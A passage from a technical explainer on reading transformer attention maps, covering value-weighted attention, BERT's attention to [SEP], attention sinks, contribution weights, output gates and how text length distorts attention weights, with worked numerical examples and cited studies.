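$$\|\tilde v_j\|^2 = v_j\,(W_O W_O^{\top})\,v_j^{\top}$$

The matrix in brackets is only 64 by 64 and needs computing once per head.

BERT adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to every value. Kobayashi and colleagues include this bias in the projected value vector. They leave out a second bias, which the layer adds after summing its heads, because a fixed vector doesn't affect how tokens interact. But the value bias is effectively fixed too, because the weights in a row add up to one and the head therefore adds the projected bias exactly once, whatever the weights are. Moving it from the values to the layer's output would change the projected lengths but not the model's predictions.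 For example, if two projected vectors are (4, 0) and (2, 0) and both include a bias of (3, 0), removing it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have equal lengths. Comparisons of lengths in models with a value bias should state whether they include it.

### BERT's attention to [SEP]

Kobayashi and colleagues developed the method partly to explain a puzzle in earlier work on BERT. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads put large weights on [SEP], the marker at the end of each segment, but that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's predictions of masked (hidden) words. They suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when the text contains nothing relevant to its function, making the attention a "no-op" (an operation with no effect), but they could not confirm this from the weights alone.

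To test the idea, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on the 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had used. Each sequence contained two consecutive paragraphs, and the average length was 122 tokens. For every head, they recorded the attention weights, the lengths of the projected value vectors and the products of the two.

[CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas received a remarkably large part of the attention weight, but their contributions were generally small when measured by the length of the vectors they supplied. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the projected value vector for each group of tokens. A value of −1 would mean that the tokens with the largest weights always had the shortest vectors, and a value of 0 would mean that weight and length were unrelated.

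| Tokens | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Full stops and commas | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Large weights on [SEP] tend to coincide with short vectors, so the product stays small, whereas weight and vector length are almost unrelated for ordinary tokens. This supports the reading of [SEP] as a no-op and suggests that BERT achieves it because the heads that put the most weight on [SEP] also tend to shrink its vector.

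An appendix to the paper instead describes these figures as correlations between the weight and the product of weight and length. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the product already contains the weight, and the weights of ordinary tokens vary far more than their lengths do. The correlation for those tokens would therefore be close to 1, not −0.06.

The correlations pool all 144 heads, so they partly reflect differences between heads, not only differences between texts within one head. If Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the value vectors before the output matrix, each head's arbitrary scale could therefore have affected the result.

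The finding is also narrower than the hypothesis it supports. It shows that [SEP] supplies short vectors where it receives large weights, but removing those vectors could still change BERT's predictions, since later layers could respond to a short vector that always points in the same direction. Clark and colleagues found evidence that predictions barely depend on attention to [SEP], which the short vectors could explain.

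### Word alignment in a translation model

The second experiment in the same paper compares attention maps with word alignments made by people, a reference that studies of attention maps usually lack. A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source word it corresponds to, as "student" corresponds to the German "Schüler". Earlier researchers had tried to read alignments from the attention weights of translation models, but the results were noisy. Kobayashi and colleagues wanted to know whether the noise came from the models or from using the weights alone.

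They trained small German-to-English transformers on proceedings of the European Parliament and examined the heads that link the English output to the German source. For each English word, they took the German word with the largest attention weight as the model's alignment, then repeated this using the German word with the longest weighted vector. They compared both sets of alignments with human ones using the alignment error rate, where lower is better.

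The model's position in the sentence mattered more than the choice between weights and lengths. When the model takes in the English word "a" and is about to produce "student", heads in early layers attend to "ein", the source of "a", while heads in later layers attend to "Schüler", the source of "student". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored the rows twice, once against the input word and once against the output word. The table shows the error rate in the best layer for models with four and eight heads per layer, averaged over five training runs.

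| Row matched with | Heads per layer | Error by weights | Error by lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input word | 4 | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Output word | 4 | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Input word | 8 | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| Output word | 8 | 49.3 | 43.4 |

Lengths did better in all four comparisons. Their score of 25.0 (lower is better) also beat the 28.4 of fast_align, a program built for word alignment, though another such program, GIZA++, scored 21.0. The improvement from 29.8 with weights to 25.0 with lengths is not large compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviation 3.7 for weights and 1.5 for lengths), but the results from the eight-head model make it more convincing. Matching a row with the wrong word increases the error far more than using weights instead of lengths, so an analyst who corrects for the values can still misread the map by labelling its rows wrongly.

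Most of the gain from using lengths instead of weights came from a single token, the end-of-sentence symbol. The models gave it heavy weights even though its projected value vector is short, much as BERT does with [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues counted an alignment to this symbol as leaving the English word unaligned. The symbol often had a larger weight than the correct source word, so the weights missed the alignment, but comparing the lengths of the weighted vectors ranked the source word first. The researchers note that earlier studies had probably excluded the symbol, but they do not report how well the weights perform without it. Excluding it would leave the ratios between the other weights in the row unchanged, and might have achieved much of the same improvement.

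The scores for whole layers also reflect more than lengths. To combine the heads in a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues added up the weights in one method, which gives every head an equal say. In the other they added up the weighted vectors and then took the length of the sum:

$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{h}\,\tilde v_j^{\,h}\Big\|$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads of the layer. A head with short vectors adds little to this sum, and vectors from different heads that point in opposite directions partly cancel. This cancellation may explain some of the difference between the two methods.

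Average vector length helped to identify the useful heads in only one of the two settings. When rows were matched with the input word, the layer with the greatest average length was also the best layer, so an analyst could have chosen it without seeing the human alignments. Heads with greater average length also tended to have lower error, with a correlation of −0.52 in one of the training runs. When rows were matched with the output word, the correlation was +0.55, and choosing the layer with the greatest average length gave an error rate of 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason for future work. Long vectors show that a head is active, but not whether it does what the analyst is looking for.

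### How much the correction changes for ordinary words

Both experiments got their clearest results from special tokens, so value-weighting may matter only for those tokens. If all other vectors had the same length, multiplying by that length would not change their order. In BERT, the lengths vary fairly little. Within a head, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.22 on average, so a typical length was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's mean.

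That range is equivalent to a change in score of between −0.25 and +0.20 points. A token at the top of the range can overtake one at the bottom only if its weight is at least 64% of the other's. Weights in a row often differ by much more than that. The figure of 0.22 also includes [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, so the lengths of ordinary words may vary even less.

Measurements from more recent models further support the objection. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Within one head, the vectors had nearly constant length except at the first token, the usual attention sink, where the typical length was 0.05 to 0.30 times the head's median, depending on the model. Weighting by length therefore lowers the first token's score by 1.2 to 3.0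 points, many times the correction for a typical word in BERT.

These measurements use the value vector before the output matrix is applied, so they do not show how much the projected vectors vary in length. An output matrix can stretch some directions more than others, so vectors of equal length can have different lengths after projection. Figures from BERT suggest how large this effect could be, although they are for the value and output matrices combined. The lengths of the vectors entering BERT's heads had a coefficient of variation of only 0.12. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the two matrices together stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others, and this accounted for most of the variation in projected length.

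The differences between ordinary words are small but also systematic. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary from most to least frequent and compared each word's rank with its projected value vector length and attention weight, both averaged over all heads. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without the special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. BERT thus limits the contribution of common words mostly through their shorter vectors, which an attention map does not show.

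For a single pair of words the resulting error is usually small, but it does not average out over a corpus because it almost always goes in the same direction. Adding up attention weights to find how much a model relies on articles and prepositions therefore tends to overestimate that reliance. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this pattern only in BERT. If it also holds in GPT-2 and LLaMA, it could be one reason why Dangal and Shakya found no improvement in retrieval when they raised the attention on such words.

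When value vectors outside the sink have nearly equal lengths, deleting the sink's column from an ordinary map ranks the remaining tokens in almost the same order as value-weighting does. Deleting the column is quicker, but it assumes that the sink contributes nothing important, which is often false. Mudarisov and colleagues found that in about 20% to 61% of heads, depending on the model and the text, the first token was still the position that most often had the largest product of weight and value length. This can happen even when the first token's value vector is a tenth of the usual length. If the usual length is 1, a weight of 0.95 gives the first token a product of 0.095, while an ordinary token with a weight of 0.02 has a product of 0.02.

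*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with small value vectors, which have little influence on a head's output, from sinks with large ones, which can dominate the output at many positions. Deleting a sink's column from the attention map would hide it in either case. Value-weighting keeps sinks with large value vectors visible, and it does not require the analyst to know in advance which tokens are sinks.

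## Direction, cancellation and tokens that collect unused attention

The vectors that a head adds together can point in opposite directions and cancel, which value-weighted attention cannot detect because it counts only their lengths. In the three-token example, A, B and C had weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and projected value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1. Suppose that these vectors are (−0.1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The head then adds

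$$0.80\,(-0.1, 0) + 0.15\,(2, 0) + 0.05\,(0, 1) = (0.22, 0.05)$$

B raises the first coordinate to 0.30, and A, which has by far the largest weight, lowers it to 0.22. An ordinary attention map and a value-weighted map would both show A as a positive amount.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a measure that has a sign. The contribution weight of position $j$ is the share of the head's output that its weighted vector supplies, measured along the direction of that output:

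$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The expression on the right separates the attention weight, the vector's relative length and its direction. The cosine is 1 when the vector points the same way as the output, 0 when the two are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contribution weights in a row add up to one because the weighted vectors add up to $o_i$.

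In the example, the squared length of the output is $0.22^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0509$. A's weighted vector is (−0.08, 0), and its dot product with the output is −0.0176. Dividing this by the squared length gives A a share of −0.35.

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

B's share is greater than one because B also has to make up for what A takes away.

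A contribution weight measures only what a token supplies along one direction. C provides the whole second coordinate, but its share is 0.05 because the output points mostly along the first. If a later layer uses only the second coordinate, C is the only one of the three tokens that affects that layer.

The shares also become very large when a head's vectors almost cancel. Suppose that two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and their vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.98, 0). The head adds only (0.01, 0), but the tokens' shares, or contribution weights, are 50 and −49. The length of the output is therefore worth recording alongside the shares. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that replaces the head's output in the formula with the combined output of all heads in the layer. The shares then add up to one across all heads and tokens, so a head's total measures how much it adds to the layer's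 output.

### What the value vectors have in common

Suppose that a head's projected value vectors share a component $m$, so that $\tilde v_j = m + d_j$. Since the weights sum to one,

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(m + d_j) = m + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, d_j$$

The head adds all of $m$ wherever it attends, and the attention weights affect only the second term. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the first has a weight of $\alpha$, the output is $(10,\, 2\alpha - 1)$, so the weights change only the second coordinate. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (10, 0.8), and swapping them gives (10, −0.8). The two rows of the map look like opposites, although the outputs are nearly the same.

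Neither the vectors' lengths nor their contribution weights show this. The two vectors have the same length, and their contribution weights for the output (10, 0.8) are 0.90 and 0.10, almost exactly the attention weights. The first token therefore appears to supply 90% of the output, even though the output would have been nearly the same without any attention to that token.

One remedy is to subtract the average of the projected value vectors before calculating the shares. The vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), the output becomes (0, 0.8), and the contribution weights become 1.125 and −0.125. The result depends on which average the analyst subtracts. Subtracting an average over one text removes what its tokens have in common, which may include information about the text as a whole, whereas subtracting an average over a large dataset removes only what the head adds to every text.

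The shared component in real models is smaller than in this example. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found an average cosine of about 0.2 between the projected value vectors of tokens other than the first. The mean of many equal-length vectors with this average cosine is about √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times as long as each vector. When a head spreads its weight evenly over many such tokens, the differences between them average out and the output is mostly the shared component.

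Models such as gpt-oss have an extra term in the softmax denominator, so the attention weights in a row add up to less than one. The component that the tokens' value vectors share shrinks with this total, which means the total affects the output even when the value vectors are nearly identical.

### Tests of contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify the tokens that a model's predictions depend on. They used Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K and from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each head, they averaged the absolute values of a token's contribution weights over the positions that could attend to it. In their removal tests, they then zeroed the projected value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens and measured the change in perplexity, which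 is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

They compared this ranking with rankings by attention weight, value-weighted attention, and value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output. Contribution weights did best and attention weights worst. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights also preserved accuracy on tasks such as MMLU for longer than removing those ranked lowest by the other measures.

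Because the ranking ignores signs, a token with a share of −0.35 ranks as more important than one with a share of 0.05. The tests therefore support using direction to judge the size of a contribution, but they do not show whether negative and positive shares affect the prediction differently.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also exclude attention sinks from removal in their main tests, because deleting them damages the attention-based rankings out of proportion to the tokens' meaning. In the appendix tests, which include sinks, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights damaged them more gradually. The researchers treat this as a fault in attention weights, which rank sinks as important. However, the comprehensiveness test counts a larger loss as evidence of a better ranking, so attention weights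 did better by that rule. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some of these as unimportant, and performance suffered early when they were removed, so a token's small share of the output does not prove that the model can do without it.

A separate analysis of LLaMA-3.1-8B measured how much of the variance in contribution weights is explained by the factors that make them up. In the table, length is relative to the length of the output, and direction is the cosine similarity with the output.

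| Ingredients multiplied together | All tokens | First token only | All but the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight, length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight, direction | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length, direction | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For tokens other than the first, attention weights explain less than half of the variance in contribution weights. Adding length raises this share only slightly, which is consistent with Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that value vectors outside the sink have similar lengths. Adding direction raises it to 0.834. When the first token is included, length helps more than direction because that token has large attention weights and a short value vector. Since a contribution weight is by definition the product of all three factors, these figures describe how the factors vary within the model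 and do not measure their effect on its predictions.

### Measuring contribution by distance

An earlier measure also takes direction into account. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, treat a token's contribution as larger the closer its vector is to the output. They apply this to a whole attention block, including the residual stream vector and the rescaling step that follows. Let $y_i$ be the block's output and $t_{ij}$ the part of it that comes from token $j$. Then

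$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1)}{\sum_n \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{in}\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues chose this sum because a few coordinates in these models are extremely large, and squaring them, as the usual length does, would let them dominate.

In the three-token example, without a residual vector, the output (0.22, 0.05) has size 0.27 by this measure. A's vector (−0.08, 0) is 0.35 away from it, B's (0.30, 0) is 0.13 away and C's (0, 0.05) is 0.22 away. The shares are 0 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.26 for C. A's opposing contribution disappears because the formula replaces negative numbers with zero. B loses some credit because its vector extends past the output, which leaves C with a larger share than the 0.05 it had before.

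Strong cancellation can make the formula fail. If the vectors (2, 0) and (−1, 0) produce the output (1, 0), both are too far from the output to receive any share, so the denominator is zero. The two vectors' contribution weights are 2 and −1. The formula is less likely to fail for a whole block, where the residual stream vector usually makes up most of the output.

Ferrando and colleagues' distance measure scored better than gradient-based methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency when tested with BERT and two related models on sentiment classification and subject-verb agreement. These scores combine the measure over all layers, so they do not show how well it works within one head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that a distance cannot distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. However, they did not include the distance measure in their removal tests, so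 their results do not show whether it identifies important tokens better or worse than their own measure.

### Where attention sinks form

An attention sink, usually the first token, draws a large share of the weight from many queries whatever its content. In a typical prompt, the first token received almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

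Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B has an average attention weight of 0.708 but an average contribution weight of 0.142. They list the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the contribution weight was 0.243, higher than the value-weighted figure of 0.147, so accounting for direction does not always reduce the first token's share below its value-weighted level.

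The first token's position seems to matter more than the word that occupies it. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's output there is that token's own value vector, while later tokens usually receive a mixture. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, reproduced this condition at the 16th token by making it attend only to itself in every layer. They counted a token as a sink in a head if its average weight was above 0.3. The proportion of heads in which the 16th token was a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect.

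Kiya and colleagues also tested the explanation on texts made of one repeated token. Averaging identical value vectors returns the same vector, so the output is unmixed even when a head spreads its weight widely. Sinks formed at these positions as predicted in three of the five models, and less consistently in the other two. A dark first column is therefore weak evidence that the first word matters.

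This may also explain why the models collapsed when Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed sinks. Zeroing the first token's value vector in every layer also means that the first token itself gets no output from the heads. If that output helps create the sink, the intervention may destroy the sink as well as remove what it supplies to other tokens.

### Explanations of what sinks do

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which explains sinks as tokens that receive the surplus attention a softmax head has to put somewhere. To test this, the researchers trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a special sink token at the start of every training text. Heads in the sink-token model consistently put their weight on that token. This model could also process long streams of text while keeping only the sink token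 and the most recent tokens in memory, whereas the ordinary model needed to keep several initial tokens as well as the recent ones.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that fits this explanation. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially in the first case and very little in the second.

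If a sink only collects unused attention, setting its value vector to zero should not affect the model's performance. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) zeroed the first token's value vector after the model had stored its keys and values, which should leave the first token's own processing intact. They did this either in all heads or only in heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.75. The table shows the resulting benchmark scores.

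| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed in high-sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

Zeroing all heads lowers the MMLU score by 25 points, which is a large loss, although Fu and colleagues call the effect negligible. The results support the resting-place explanation for heads that attend to the first token most of the time. In some of Qwen3-8B's other heads, the first token must supply something the model uses.

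Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that training produces so many resting heads because sinks slow this mixing. A change in one token affects another through chains of heads in successive layers, and the paper's upper limit on the effect depends on the product of the attention weights along each chain. If two heads in a chain each have a weight of 0.3, the product is 0.09. If a sink then takes 80% of the weight in both rows, the weights fall to 0.06 each and the product to 0.0036.

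In Gemma 7B, the effect of replacing one word (for example, "greatest" with "best") spread much further through the text when the marker at the start was removed. The theory that sinks limit this spread also predicts stronger sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family shows this pattern. The Gemma experiment is less conclusive, because removing the marker may also harm the model by giving it unfamiliar input. The theory is compatible with the idea that sinks collect unused attention, since a head that adds little at one position also mixes little information into it.

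Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue instead that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the others average about +0.2 with one another. Small attention weights on many tokens can therefore add up to an unwanted contribution in their shared direction, which the sink's vector partly cancels. They tested this by shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, which they would not expect if the sink were a passive placeholder.

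Their cosines give a rough estimate of how strong the cancellation could be. Suppose the other vectors have length 1, the sink's vector has length 0.1, and the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over many tokens. With a sink weight of 0.7, the output has length 0.120, compared with 0.134 if the sink's vector were zero, and its component in the shared direction is 23% smaller. With a sink weight above 0.8, the output is longer than it would be if the sink's vector were zero, but its component in the shared direction is still smaller. Under these assumptions, a sink changes the output's direction more than its length.

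The shrinking test shows that the sink's value vector matters, but not that cancellation is the reason. It shrinks both the part of the vector that opposes the other tokens and the part perpendicular to the shared direction. Later layers may depend on a small, nearly constant vector that the heads usually add. Shrinking only the opposing part would be a more direct test. The result is consistent with the benchmarks of Fu and colleagues, where zeroing the first token's value vector in all heads also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores. They found no harm when they zeroed it only in the heads with the highest sink weights, so if suppression occurs in that model, it probably matters most in heads that divide their weight between the sink and other tokens.

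A sink can also supply information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish resting sinks from broadcasting sinks, which add a substantial shared vector at many positions. Both kinds produce the same dark column in a map. When a sink receives nearly all the weight, the output is small only if the sink's value vector is short, so the vector's length helps to tell the two kinds apart. In a large vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of words, they found resting sinks mainly in the early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcasting sinks appeared mainly in deeper layers and had value vectors of ordinary length. Setting the value vectors to zero changed the final representations little for resting sinks but substantially for broadcasting sinks.

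Language models may contain both kinds as well. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trained a classifier to detect false answers from the amount of attention that sinks receive. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, though the paper acknowledges that this is only a correlation. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that models that handle several kinds of input performed better after an intervention that strengthened the part of each head's output that points along the sink's value vector. This would be surprising if every sink were idle.

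### Deleting a sink and rescaling the row

People often make a map more readable by deleting the sink's column and rescaling each row's remaining weights to add up to one. Weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, with the sink first, become 0.80 and 0.20. The new row makes the head appear to attend strongly to the second token, although the head gave that token only 4% of its weight.

The calculation by Fu and colleagues makes clear what the rescaling hides. Let $\alpha_{is}$ be the weight on the sink. If the sink's value vector is zero, then

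$$o_i = (1 - \alpha_{is}) \sum_{j \ne s} \hat\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad \hat\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{is}}$$

The rescaled weights $\hat\alpha_{ij}$ show how the head divided its attention among the other tokens, and the factor in front, $1 - \alpha_{is}$, shows how much of their average it added. If the other two tokens have the projected value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), they contribute (0.04, 0.01) in a row of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, but (0.80, 0.20), 20 times as much, in a row of 0, 0.80 and 0.20. The two rows look identical after rescaling, so the factor should be reported beside each one. If the sink's value vector is not close to zero, the head also adds $\alpha_{is}\tilde v_s$, which the rescaled map omits.

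In models with more than one sink, the factor must exclude the weight on all of them. Fu and colleagues note that in DeepSeek-V4 the first token can still receive substantial attention even though the model has a learned term for absorbing it. They suggest identifying sinks by their combination of large weights and short value vectors, which would leave broadcasting sinks in the map.

Removing a sink from a running model differs from zeroing its value vector. When the sink is removed, softmax rescales the row, so the head adds 20 times as much from the other two tokens. When only the value vector is zeroed, their weights stay at 0.04 and 0.01. In the vision transformers studied by Fesser and colleagues, zeroing the value of a resting sink had little effect, but removing attention to it was disruptive. Damage after deleting a sink is therefore weak evidence that the sink carried information,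 because the deletion also increases the weights of the other tokens in the row.

### Output gates

Some models let a head reduce its output after softmax. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a sigmoid gate that the model computes from the vector at the receiving position. If $g_i$ contains one number between zero and one for each coordinate of the head's output, the calculation becomes

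$$o_i = \Big(g_i \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(g_i \odot v_j)\,W_O$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. In the gated models, first-token attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, according to Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, and Qwen3-Next adopted the design. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another recent model with a gate for each coordinate.

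An attention map of a gated model shows the weights before the gate scales them. *TSGate* (2026) explains that, in image-generation models, the gate leaves these weights unchanged, but the effective weights that reach the output add up to the gate's value instead of one. With a gate of 0.05, a token with a weight of 0.80 has an effective weight of 0.04.

Idle heads are therefore harder to recognise in gated models. In an ordinary model, an idle head often has a dark column at the first token, and in gpt-oss its row may have a low total. A gated head can reduce its output almost to zero while its row still adds up to one, with a dark square at an ordinary word. Kim and colleagues measured the gate's effect along selected directions in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The gate preserved less than 5% of the squared length, which is at most about a fifth of the original length.

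Contribution weights can also fail to reflect a head's gate. If the head has a single gate value for all its coordinates, the gate multiplies every token's vector and the head's output by the same number, which cancels in the formula. Each token's share of the head's output is therefore the same whether the gate is 1 or 0.001. Measuring the shares against the layer's combined output avoids this problem.

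A gate with a separate value for each coordinate can also change how the tokens rank by the size of their contributions. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and value vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 4), and that $W_O$ leaves vectors as they are. Without a gate, the first token supplies a vector of length 0.9 and the second a vector of length 0.4. A gate of (0.05, 0.9) reduces these lengths to 0.045 and 0.36, so the second token supplies eight times as much as the first. Both value-weighted attention and contribution weights must therefore use $(g_i \odot v_j)\,W_O$ as the projected value vector in such models. This vector depends on the receiving position as well as the attended token, so the analyst must recalculate it for every row.

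## Comparing a head across sentences and heads with one another

Describing what a head does in general requires comparing its weights across many sentences, and often with the weights of other heads. Most of these comparisons fail if they use raw weights. Each weight is a share of one row's total, and rows differ in how many tokens share that total and how well those tokens match the query. Heads also differ in what they add to the residual stream for the same weight.

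### How a longer text lowers a weight

Suppose that a head scores one token 2 points above all the others in a row, and that the others have equal scores. With $n$ tokens in the row, the token's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + (n-1)}$$

If one token scores 2 points above the others, which are all tied, softmax gives it a weight of 0.451 among 10 tokens, 0.069 among 100 and 0.007 among 1,000. Its key matches the query equally well each time, but its square on the attention map fades from grey to almost white. To keep a weight of 0.451, the token would need a lead of 4.4 points among 100 tokens and 6.7 points among 1,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

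Real heads cannot increase the lead indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the highest and lowest scores in a row of $n$ tokens differ by $\delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. It also proves that $\delta$ has a fixed upper limit in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every weight becomes tiny if the text is long enough. When the language model Gemma 2B was run on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across its heads. At that value, a head can give no token in a 4,000-token row more than about 7% of its weight. The largest $\delta$ was 14.8, which is enough to put nearly all the weight on one token, so some heads lose their peaks much sooner than others as the text gets longer.

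Veličković and colleagues also trained a small single-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the largest item at those sizes, but spread its weight more and more evenly as they kept doubling the number of items. Someone comparing the maps could easily mistake this for a change in what the head responds to.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* measures the effect in a model with 600 million parameters that has to name the one relevant document among many in its context. In layer 19, the relevant document contributed a vector 0.91 times as long as the layer's whole attention output when there were 500 documents, but only 0.01 times as long when there were 10,000, although the whole output had shrunk by just 36%. The relevant document's own scores also fell, so the number of documents was only part of the cause. Still, a version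 of the model that multiplies its scores by a factor growing with the logarithm of the number of documents named the right one more than 16% of the time on web search queries with 10,000 documents, compared with 0.2% for the original.

### Correcting for length

The table shows the results of applying three corrections to the token with a 2-point lead. A good correction would give the same number in every row.

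| Tokens in the row | Weight | Multiple of the uniform weight | Entropy divided by its maximum | Log-odds plus $\ln(n-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.451 | 4.5 | 0.823 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 6.9 | 0.983 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 7.3 | 0.999 | 2 |

A head that attended equally to all $n$ tokens would give each a weight of $1/n$. If one token's score leads the others by 2 points, its weight divided by $1/n$ is fairly stable above 100 tokens and levels off near $e^2 \approx 7.4$. This multiple works badly for strong peaks because it can never exceed $n$. For a lead of 6 points, it is 9.8 at 10 tokens, 80 at 100 and 288 at 1,000.

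Entropy, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, measures how evenly a row spreads its weight. It is zero when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens have the same weight. Dividing by $\ln n$ therefore seems to put rows of different lengths on one scale. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, used this ratio to predict how long people take to read each word. Their statistical models did not converge properly with unadjusted entropy, and the adjusted version improved the predictions.

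The ratio still depends on length. In the table, it rises almost to its maximum of 1 as length increases, although the token's lead never changes. For a head that always divides all its weight equally among five tokens, it falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and then to 0.23. A difference in this ratio between a short text and a long one could therefore come from length alone, and whether the ratio rises or falls with length depends on the kind of head.

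The log-odds of a weight are $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Adding $\ln(n-1)$ recovers the lead of 2 points exactly at every length, but only because all the rivals have equal scores. In general,

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \ln(n-1) = s_j - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} e^{s_k}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the token's score minus a kind of average of the other tokens' scores, weighted towards the highest. One high-scoring token can therefore change the result. Suppose one of the 100 tokens is an attention sink with 80% of the weight, and the token of interest scores 2 points above the other 98. The corrected log-odds drop from 2 to 0.34. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the row brings the figure back to 2, but the rescaled row no longer shows how much the head added.

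It is often simpler to pick a reference token that occurs in both texts and compare $\ln(\alpha_j/\alpha_{\text{ref}})$. This is the difference between the scores of token $j$ and the reference token, so it does not depend on the other tokens' scores. The difficulty is then choosing a reference token that the head scores the same way in both texts.

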